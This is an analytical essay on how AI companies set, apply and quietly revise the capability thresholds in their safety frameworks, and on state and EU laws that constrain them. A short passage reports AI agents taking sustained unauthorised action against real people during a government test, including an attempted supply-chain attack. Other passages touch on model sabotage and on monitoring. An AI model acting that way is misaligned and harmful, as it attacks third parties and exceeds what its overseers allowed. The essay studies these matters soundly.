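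Within eight months, the public was using a stronger model than the one Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Better safeguards are one explanation. In April Anthropic had to either release the model with its hacking skills or withhold it, but by June it could release the model and block much of the hacking. Rivals were also catching up. Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks predicted in Briefly's *OpenAI plans staggered rollout of new model over cybersecurity risk* that similar models were weeks or months away, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack the same month. Holding Fable 5 back for longer would therefore have protected people less than holding back Mythos Preview had.

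Anthropic never set a condition for ending the restriction. It could have said in April that a model of this class would go on general sale once testers had spent a month trying and failing to get hacking help from it despite the safeguards. Outsiders could then have checked in June whether Anthropic had met its own standard, as they could have with a threshold. Without such a condition, they can't easily tell whether Anthropic had learned how to release such a model safely or had grown used to having it.

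Vetting users also does not prevent harm from actions a model takes without authorisation. During a routine test at AISI, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in the incident. The user was AISI itself, a government laboratory that any vetting scheme would approve.

### First releases and later ones

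If reaching a threshold had become a formality, later releases at each level should have looser conditions than the first. Mostly they don't.

| Level | First release | A later release |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3, weapons | Claude Opus 4: general access with new classifiers and security | Claude Fable 5.1: general access with classifiers, a bug bounty and protected weights |
| High, cyber | GPT-5.3-Codex: refusals, monitors, and a weaker model for risky requests | GPT-5.6 Sol: more classifiers and wider protection against jailbreaks |
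| Critical, cyber | GPT-6 Astra: paused work, stricter internal security, advanced abilities for a few testers | GPT-6.2 Astra: separate vetting for cyber functions |
| No threshold | Claude Mythos Preview: selected organisations only | Claude Fable 5: general access, with a weaker model for some requests |

The clearest loosening is in the last row, where no written rule applied. Where a threshold applied, the company kept its safeguards or added to them. Four pairs are too few to prove that the thresholds caused this difference, and the two cyber levels have been in use for less than a year.

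The companies' stated reasons changed more than their safeguards did. For Opus 4, Anthropic published a full report on why and how it was activating ASL-3. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, but earlier models had already been treated as High in biology. For biology, OpenAI wrote in the system card that the model was being treated as High "like other recent models" and had the same safeguards. This brevity was sensible because there was little new to explain, but it left open whether safeguards designed for an earlier model are still adequate for a stronger one.

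Companies have openly cited precedent to justify precautions. When OpenAI announced its suspicions about Astra, it said it had strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology, and that it was "applying the same principle here". Anthropic's sabotage reports followed from a promise it had made alongside an earlier model. Neither company argued in these announcements that a new model was safe because the last one had caused no disaster.

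Outside testing is harder to compare. Irregular examined both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra before its release. AISI published its Zero Energy results 89 days after Astra came out, when Astra's successor was already on sale. A network that takes five months to build can't be ready for every model, but customers had been using Astra all that time without knowing how it would perform on Zero Energy.

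### Two readings of the record

OpenAI's response to Astra is the best evidence that thresholds work. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote down what it would do about a Critical model. Sixteen months later, it had reason to suspect that it had built one. It announced this within a day of reaching that conclusion, stopped work that didn't meet its new rules and accepted a large monitoring expense. Refusals of dangerous requests rose by more than 30 percentage points. OpenAI did all this for a model that it could have called High, which is evidence against the view that safety frameworks are public relations.

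However, every model in these sequences that reached a threshold, or might have, was eventually released. The same company set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI announced Astra's refusal rate, but no minimum it had to meet. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, a blog post from September, describes restricted top models as the industry's new normal: "Everybody now has a model you're not allowed to use." On this view, a threshold has become a stage in a product launch, after which the public gets a filtered version of the model and approved customers get fuller access.

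Both accounts fit most of the facts, because a working threshold and a routine one produce the same result whenever the safeguards are ready in time. The results would differ only for a model whose safeguards weren't good enough. Astra came closest to that case, and OpenAI did wait to release it, though for weeks rather than months. The thresholds therefore set conditions on these releases and delayed one of them. Neither company has yet had to show whether a threshold could keep a finished, profitable model off the market.

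OpenAI's remaining threshold in biology, Critical, may provide such a case. Astra is still below it, and OpenAI published how far below. In a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30 and Astra 0.40, and the provisional warning level is 0.60. Two more gains of that size would reach it. In another test, on the shells of viruses used in gene therapy, the two models scored almost the same, 0.529 and 0.528, against a warning level of 0.600. Anyone can follow these scores from one system card to the next and see whether OpenAI acts when they reach the warning levels.

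OpenAI has been less exact about monitoring. It writes that it will not accept a decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that they behave well. This limit is effectively a threshold, and it concerns the safeguard that OpenAI most needed in July. If OpenAI publishes the limit before it tests the next model, outsiders will be able to tell whether the model has crossed it.

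## How thresholds are revised

If OpenAI publishes a limit on lost monitoring ability, it can later rewrite that limit. Developers write and revise their own frameworks, and they have good reasons to revise them. The first thresholds described abilities that no model had yet, and some tests for those abilities have since become too easy to be useful. But a company that can revise its thresholds can also weaken a good one so that its next model doesn't cross it. Stelling and colleagues observed that without a list of changes, outsiders can't tell whether a developer is adapting its framework or weakening it.

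### Who decides, and what they publish

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the scaling policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can veto the choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports, but not changes to the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. It requires no notice period, so the public may first hear of a change on the day it takes effect.

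Companies describe their revisions in different ways. Zhu compared 19 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for each of its five pairs. Six other pairs came with a list of changes and four with a prose explanation. The remaining four, all from xAI, came with no explanation.

Developers also replaced nine files without changing the version number. Most replacements only fixed typos, links or formatting. But in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the description of which models its framework covered. The framework, still labelled version 1.1, then no longer covered models that only equalled the best existing ones.

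### Anthropic's first rewrite

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 included a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. A model that reached this threshold would have needed stricter safeguards. In October 2024, version 2.0 turned the threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it leads to more testing and faster preparation of the safeguards but doesn't automatically require them.

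Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the dangers, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3 at the levels it had first considered. It is reasonable to replace a placeholder once you understand the problem better, but Anthropic cited no experiment or incident that had changed its mind, so outsiders had little evidence to check. The same revision added a threshold for models that significantly speed up AI development. Two years later, that threshold became the most contested part of the policy.

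Version 2.0 also dropped the original policy's safety buffer, which required that a model still be below the threshold if its effective compute grew sixfold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the example Anthropic now uses, sixfold growth takes nearly ten months. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's abilities, because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to say how large the buffer should be.

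Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance. Instead, its staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and that a fixed test might miss a new danger. This reasoning has held up well, as the saturation of Cybench showed. The drawback is that people choose more of the evidence after they have seen the model.

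When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy, it admitted that it had not fully complied with the previous version. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one field weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better compliance tracking. The new policy doubled the interval between evaluations and removed the buffer.

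A company may struggle to follow a rule because the rule is bad or merely because it is inconvenient. The three-day delay is weak evidence for doubling the interval between evaluations, but Anthropic also reported that the short interval had left too little time for better testing. Outsiders can weigh these reasons only because Anthropic disclosed its own lapses.

### Two small revisions before Claude Opus 4

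In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. Both changes made the policy more specific about dangers beyond those ASL-3 was meant to handle.

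But in the same revision, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Fifty-two days after the revision, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, by which time the old promise would have required it to define the ASL-4 evaluations.

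Version 2.2, which came eight days before Opus 4, widened the group of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard need not protect against. In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. For automated research, it said the main danger was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

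These arguments are sensible about the most likely route to harm but less convincing about the worst case, because one employee who leaked the weights could give everyone a model without working classifiers. They also used no evidence that had appeared since the previous version, so Anthropic could have made the same case months earlier, when it wouldn't have looked like a concession to an imminent release.

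### The end of the pause commitment

In two stages, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. The 2023 policy committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to comply with its safety procedures. Version 2.0 of the policy said that if Anthropic couldn't put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk. It allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim measures.

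Zhu counts this as a weakening that Anthropic never identified. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Both descriptions have some merit. The interim measures had to give the same assurance as the full safeguards, so the change didn't allow Anthropic to proceed without adequate protection. But outsiders can verify a pause more easily than they can verify that interim measures give the same assurance.

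Some strict commitments stayed in place for another 16 months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause training if a model proved as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, and would resume only once that security was in place. The policy also provided for deleting a model's weights.

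Version 3.0 removed these promises in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and wanted unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It mainly argued that if one company paused alone, the least careful companies could end up in front. It replaced the pause with regular Risk Reports, a public roadmap of safety goals and commitments that depend on what competitors do.

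Critics can argue that a promise to pause matters most when rivals continue development, because that is when a company that pauses risks falling behind. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had faced that situation. Earlier versions of its policy had warned that it might relax its safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones, so the promise was always conditional, though many readers had thought it was firm.

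Williams and Freund narrowly sided with Anthropic. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it wouldn't follow, and they valued the new reports, although these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

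Anthropic has since slowed down without a rule requiring it to. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its safeguards. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, shorter than the 60 to 90 days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended for the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic hoped to formalise such steps over time. Until then, the company can drop them without revising any policy.

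### Rewording the threshold for automated research

Anthropic revised one threshold twice in five months. In version 3.0, part of the test for automated AI research was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic reported that readers had found this ambiguous, because it could mean either that AI models were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic specified that it meant models improving twice as fast.

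Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. If researchers have ideas twice as quickly but must wait for the same number of chips to test them, models may improve only slightly faster. Of the two readings, the revision settled on doubled progress, which a company would probably reach later. Anthropic said it had meant this all along and described the change as mostly a clarification.

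In July, version 3.4 addressed a harder case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI made a significant contribution was 10 points a year on some index. Without AI, progress would by now have slowed to 5 points a year, but AI tools keep it at 10. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but models are improving no faster than before. Under the July wording, a company in this position hasn't reached the threshold, which would require 20 points a year.

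Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is supposed to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which better models build better models at an increasing pace. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown, progress may well continue at the same rate. Still, the company in the example would depend on AI for half of its progress and would need to know whether it could trust the AI's work.

By July, Anthropic had also removed the years 2018 to 2024 from the definition. The definition now compared progress with the fastest rate over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, and with the rate Anthropic would expect without such help. This baseline can rise if progress speeds up for other reasons, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025. If progress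 without significant help from AI ran at 10 points a year until 2024 and then at 15 for at least three generations of models, the rate needed to reach the threshold would rise from 20 to 30 points a year.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July, a week after the new wording in version 3.4 took effect, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold. By METR's calculation, figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's report implied that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling.

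Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold by July. But Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already, as thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The result was so close to 2 that the choice of baseline could decide the answer.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, didn't appear to meet the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

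Four months after rewording the threshold, Anthropic declared that it had met the new version, partly on the basis of forecasts. This counts against the suspicion that it reworded the threshold to avoid reaching it. However, version 3.0 had already made the consequences of such a declaration less burdensome. Anthropic now has to carry out ambitious security projects, log and analyse all its critical AI development, and publish reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It doesn't have to pause unless one of its commitments about competitors applies.

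UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering another update, intended to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2023 trial framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each field. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical. OpenAI said the lower levels had played no part in its day-to-day preparedness work, but Medium had been the highest rating at which a model could be deployed. The new version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimise" the risk of severe harm, which leaves more to judgement. Readers also lost an early signal, because OpenAI no longer reports when a model rises from Low to Medium.

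The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework removed its thresholds for persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead address the danger through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. Persuasion is hard to test, and its harms are often gradual, so it fits poorly in a framework about sudden catastrophes. However, Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation, and the European code requires developers to consider that risk.

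OpenAI listed twelve changes in an appendix. Zhu found that none mentioned that OpenAI had dropped its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access". The 2025 version has only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. The list also omitted the new exemption for models distilled or fine-tuned from a parent below the High threshold.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September 2025, it changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The 2x figure was only an example, but outsiders could use it in their own calculations. Under the new wording, Google DeepMind could decide that progress at twice the earlier rate isn't a substantial acceleration, or choose a faster period for comparison.

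The same edit, which Google DeepMind said "sharpened" its definitions, also changed the verb in the threshold. The threshold had covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and now covers only one that "has been used" to do so. A newly trained model that could double the rate of progress wouldn't reach the threshold until somebody used it to speed up development. Anthropic's wording, by contrast, allows a company to act on what it expects.

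### Measuring silent revision

These examples might be unrepresentative, so Zhu traced individual commitments across twelve pairs of framework versions from seven developers. He drew on a collection of every public framework he could retrieve from the twelve companies that have one. The coding sheet has 710 entries, including commitments that appear only in the later version of a pair.

Zhu looked for each commitment from the earlier version in the later one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A change is material if it alters the scope, trigger, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence of a commitment. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material because it weakens the commitment, but renumbering a section isn't. Zhu then asked what a reader would learn about each material change from the developer's account of the revision.

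Eight of the twelve pairs had such an account. They contained 392 material changes.

| What the account tells a reader | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Which commitment or group of commitments changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing specific enough to identify the change | 118 | 30% |

Under Zhu's strict test, a change is silent unless the account gives both the commitment that changed and the direction of the change. By this test, 64% of changes were silent. The lenient test counts a change as silent only if the account doesn't identify it at all, which lowers the figure to 30%. Google DeepMind's remark about sharpened definitions passes the lenient test because it points readers to the definitions, but it fails the strict one.

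Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share varied a lot between revisions.

| Revision | Share of changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment | Commitments added | Silent on the strict measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 82% | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 93% | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 94% | 10 | 57% |
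| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 74% | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 38% | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 46% | 57 | 67% |

Zhu counted 173 added commitments separately. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share of weakenings would fall from 75% to about 48%. That would be too generous, since a new commitment may be only a statement that the company might do something. But leaving additions out makes a company that replaces one kind of rule with another appear only to have dropped commitments. Anthropic, for example, introduced its Risk Reports in the same revision that removed the pause.

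Developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. So developers mentioned the subject of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but were less likely to make clear whether the rule had become weaker or stronger.

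It isn't clear that longer explanations disclosed more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet even by the lenient measure it failed to mention 27 of the 86 material changes. One of these removed the list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, which had included cyber operations.

A redline, a copy of the policy with the edits marked, shows changes more completely than a written summary. Zhu traced one redline in full, for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, and found that it marked all five material changes. By the strict measure, Anthropic's written summaries omitted two of the five. The redline didn't make clear whether those two changes strengthened or weakened the policy, so readers also need a list that gives the direction of each change.

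### How far to trust the figures

Zhu wrote the coding rules, used Claude models for the first round of coding and for checking it, and settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. There is no sign that using its models favoured it, and its revision to version 3.0 has one of the highest shares of weakenings.

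The coders agreed closely on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less on whether the developer had announced it. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, agreement on that question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate dropped from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%, so the lenient rate is less reliable.

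Two counting rules also affect the results. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another. Leaving out these 54 mixed cases still gives a share of 70%. Splitting a framework into many small commitments also makes silence look more common, because a company may describe several changes in one sentence. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49%.

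The total also gives every commitment equal weight. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. That counts as one weakening, as does dropping a promise to pause training, which matters far more. A weakening isn't necessarily a mistake, because the old rule may have been useless.

The study can't show why companies left changes out. Under Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, people describe the changes they have in mind and overlook the rest. That would produce gaps but no bias towards hiding weakenings. Organisations may also make themselves look better to outsiders than their conduct deserves, which would produce such a bias. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits the pattern better but doesn't infer intent. The people who write the announcements may simply be proud of what they have added.

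### Telling learning from retreat

Timing is the easiest clue to check, and several of Anthropic's revisions came awkwardly close to a model's announcement or release. It published version 3.1 five days before announcing Claude Mythos Preview, and version 3.3, which reworded the threshold for novel weapons, 14 days before releasing Claude Fable 5. The day before that release, it also revised the novel-weapons and automated-research thresholds in a separate compliance document. It has since withdrawn the older versions of that document, so outsiders can't compare them.

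But a company that releases models often will sometimes revise its policy shortly before a release by coincidence. If a new top model comes out every ten weeks, a revision on a random day has a 20% chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. Two of Anthropic's five revisions in 2026 fell in that window, and at that rate the chance of at least two doing so by luck is about 26%. The timing is more suspicious when the revised rule was about to bind the model being released, as the insider rule was for Opus 4.

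A 30-day notice period for changes that loosen a rule would remove much of the doubt. The insider exclusion would then have taken effect on 13 June 2025, three weeks after Opus 4 came out, so Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, delay the model or openly declare an exception. Urgent changes that tighten a rule could still take effect immediately.

Whether a developer tightens or loosens its rules also helps show whether it is learning, but mainly over several revisions, because a single loosening proves little, particularly if the original rule was a guess. A developer that is learning should sometimes tighten its rules. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened, and added the lower tracked levels. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers over outside review.

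Disclosure matters because a developer that is confident in its reasons can state the change plainly. Meta wrote in its changelog that the response to a High risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". That is a major loosening, but readers could find it without comparing two documents. By contrast, in June 2026 xAI replaced a numerical limit on its models' rate of dishonesty with a general standard and published no account of the revision.

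The best evidence that a revision reflects learning is a fact the developer didn't have when it wrote the rule. The table applies all four tests to Anthropic's most disputed changes.

| Change | Timing | Direction | Disclosure | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders excluded, May 2025 | 8 days before the first model it applied to | Looser | Redline and reasons | None cited |
| Pause replaced, February 2026 | The day internal use of Mythos Preview began | Looser, with new reporting duties | Main change explained, many details omitted | An argument about rivals, before the situation had arisen |
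| Novel weapons threshold reworded, May 2026 | 14 days before Claude Fable 5 | Harder to reach | Redline, after a warning in April | Existing models already met the literal wording |
| Research threshold reworded, July 2026 | A week before the date its next Risk Report covered | Harder to reach in some cases | Redline and reasons | A problem raised in discussion, not a measurement |

The insider exclusion looks most like a retreat. The change to the novel weapons threshold looks most like learning, because Anthropic had pointed out the flaw in the old wording before changing it. In the new text, Anthropic also suggests comparing a model with the best AI available in 2023, which gives the threshold a fixed baseline.

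Anthropic's policy says the company will strive not to make the goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. It could apply the same principle to thresholds by assessing the next model under both the old and the new wording and publishing both results. If the results matched, the revision would have made no difference to that release. If the model had reached only the old threshold, Anthropic would have to explain why the danger described by that threshold no longer called for the same response.

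## What outside rules and reviewers can hold in place

A developer could promise to assess its next model under both the old and the new wording of a threshold, but it could also drop that promise as soon as it became awkward. Even a careful, honest company might do so, because a rule that was wise when it was written can look like a mistake when it has to be applied.

### Why companies break good rules

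Economists call this problem time inconsistency. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued that a government that always chooses the best policy for the present situation can do worse than one that binds itself to a rule. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. But people know that once the houses are there, building dams will be the government's best choice, so they build anyway and the government then builds the dams.

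This government loses because people act now on what they expect it to do later, not because it is short-sighted or misinformed. Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a product, letting everyone copy it would do the most good, but a government known for doing that would get fewer inventions.

The imaginary developer can face a similar problem internally. Suppose it announces that it will delay Model 7 unless the safeguards are ready, and leaves its product team to build them. The team gets credit for releasing on time and would rather avoid the extra work.

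| Outcome | Value to the company | Value to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards built, model released on time | 8 | 3 |
| No safeguards, model released anyway | 4 | 5 |
| No safeguards, model delayed | 3 | 1 |

If the team believes the announcement, it builds the safeguards, because it would get 3 for building them and 1 for skipping them. But the team can work out that if there were no safeguards on release day, the company would get 4 from releasing and 3 from delaying, so it would release. The team therefore skips the work and gets 5, and the company gets 4 when it could have had 8.

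Suppose a regulator fines the company 2 points for releasing without safeguards. Releasing without them is then worth only 2, so the company would delay. The team sees this and builds the safeguards, and the company gets its 8 without paying the fine. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes the same benefit in economic policy, where rules make officials' announcements credible. But the fine works only if it exceeds what the company gains by breaking its rule, which here is 1 point.

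The example assumes that nobody learns anything between the announcement and the release. If the company discovered that Model 7 was harmless, it should change its mind, and the fine would penalize it for a correct decision. Much therefore depends on what an outside body holds fixed. It can fix the threshold, how to measure whether a model has reached it, the procedure for revising it, or the consequence of reaching it.

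### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws for large frontier developers, defined as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires the framework to describe the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

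| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who sets the thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, within limits |
| Duty after changing the framework | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Send it to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
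| Outside check | Developer describes its use of outsiders | Same | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Power to take a dangerous model off the market | None | None | None | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The states thus turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty without deciding what the company should promise. California's attorney general can sue if the imaginary developer keeps its threshold at 70 and releases Model 7 without the safeguards in its framework. But the developer can avoid this violation by first raising the threshold to 90. It could do this the day before the release and publish the new framework four weeks after the release. A careful reader might notice the change sooner, because the company must publish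 a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases the model and can't make materially misleading statements about how it follows its framework.

The fines are also small. A company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that these laws cover, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If delaying a model for a month would cost the company more than $1 million, the fine alone won't change its decision, though a public lawsuit might.

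On one point, the state laws are stricter than several companies' own frameworks. They exclude dangers from information that anyone could already find in a similar form, but only from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer can't use this exclusion merely because a rival's model provides the same information. The baseline for comparison therefore stays roughly the same when rivals release more dangerous models.

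New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. More important for thresholds, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations and consider additional publication requirements. The office could probably ask for better accounts of revisions without a new law.

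The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further on measurement by requiring, from 2028, an annual audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must assess the company's internal controls, and writes a report that the developer publishes with redactions. Illinois passed the act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

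*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that these audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could therefore catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run, but would have no basis in the act for arguing that a threshold of 90 should be 70.

### What Europe adds

The EU's rules cover more of the framework, at least for companies that have signed its voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that haven't signed must show by other means that they comply with the rules.

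Signatories define their own risk tiers, which resemble capability thresholds, but the code restricts how they do it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the developer hasn't reached. OpenAI's newest models have reached Critical for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework, so the code appears to require another tier unless OpenAI has defined one elsewhere. Developers must also leave safety margins to allow for weak tests, abilities that appear after testing and ways around the safeguards.

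The code also asks developers to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. This makes it easier to spot a company revising a tier for its own convenience. If a company had forecast that it would reach a tier in March and then rewrote the tier in February, the AI Office would have the forecast on file.

A developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, but the European Commission can later overrule that judgment. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, which is enough to influence a decision about a few weeks' delay.

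The AI Office needs skilled staff to use these powers well. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. Without such staff, the office can enforce a threshold that a company has plainly crossed, but it will struggle to contest a company's claim that a model is still below the threshold.

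### A duty to list every change

None of these laws stops a developer from loosening its framework or ensures that readers can tell when it has. Zhu found that developers' accounts failed to make most material changes clear, and thinks the legislators asked for the wrong document. California requires a justification, which explains why a framework changed. The EU requires a changelog describing how and why it changed, but a developer can meet that requirement with a general remark.

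Suppose the imaginary developer writes that it has "updated its thresholds to reflect the latest evidence". That justification may be true, but Zhu would also require the developer to list each changed commitment and state whether it became stronger or weaker, as in "Threshold for dangerous ability raised from 70 to 90. Weaker." Readers could then check the entry against the old and new texts. Zhu would also accept a redline, although a long one may hide an important change among minor corrections.

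Some evidence favors lists over essays. Across the eight revisions that came with an account, developers that published more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unclear, while the length of the account mattered less. Microsoft described 21 material changes in six items and left 86% of them unclear by the strict test. OpenAI described 42 in twelve items and left 57% unclear. Eight revisions are too few to confirm the pattern.

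These revisions are also too few to judge California's law, but the early signs aren't encouraging. The share of unclear changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after.

Requiring developers to list every change to their frameworks would help auditors most. An Illinois auditor who reads only the current framework will treat rules that were weakened earlier as the normal standard. With a complete list, the auditor could tell the public that the company complied this year with a rule it had loosened twice. The AI Office could start comparing versions without any new law, because it already receives every signatory's updates. However, the requirement would govern only the procedure for revision, so a developer willing to admit that it was weakening a threshold could still weaken it.

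### Washington decides model by model

The strongest intervention in a release so far relied on export controls, not on a capability threshold in any company's framework. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to keep it and Claude Mythos 5 off the market from 12 June to 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

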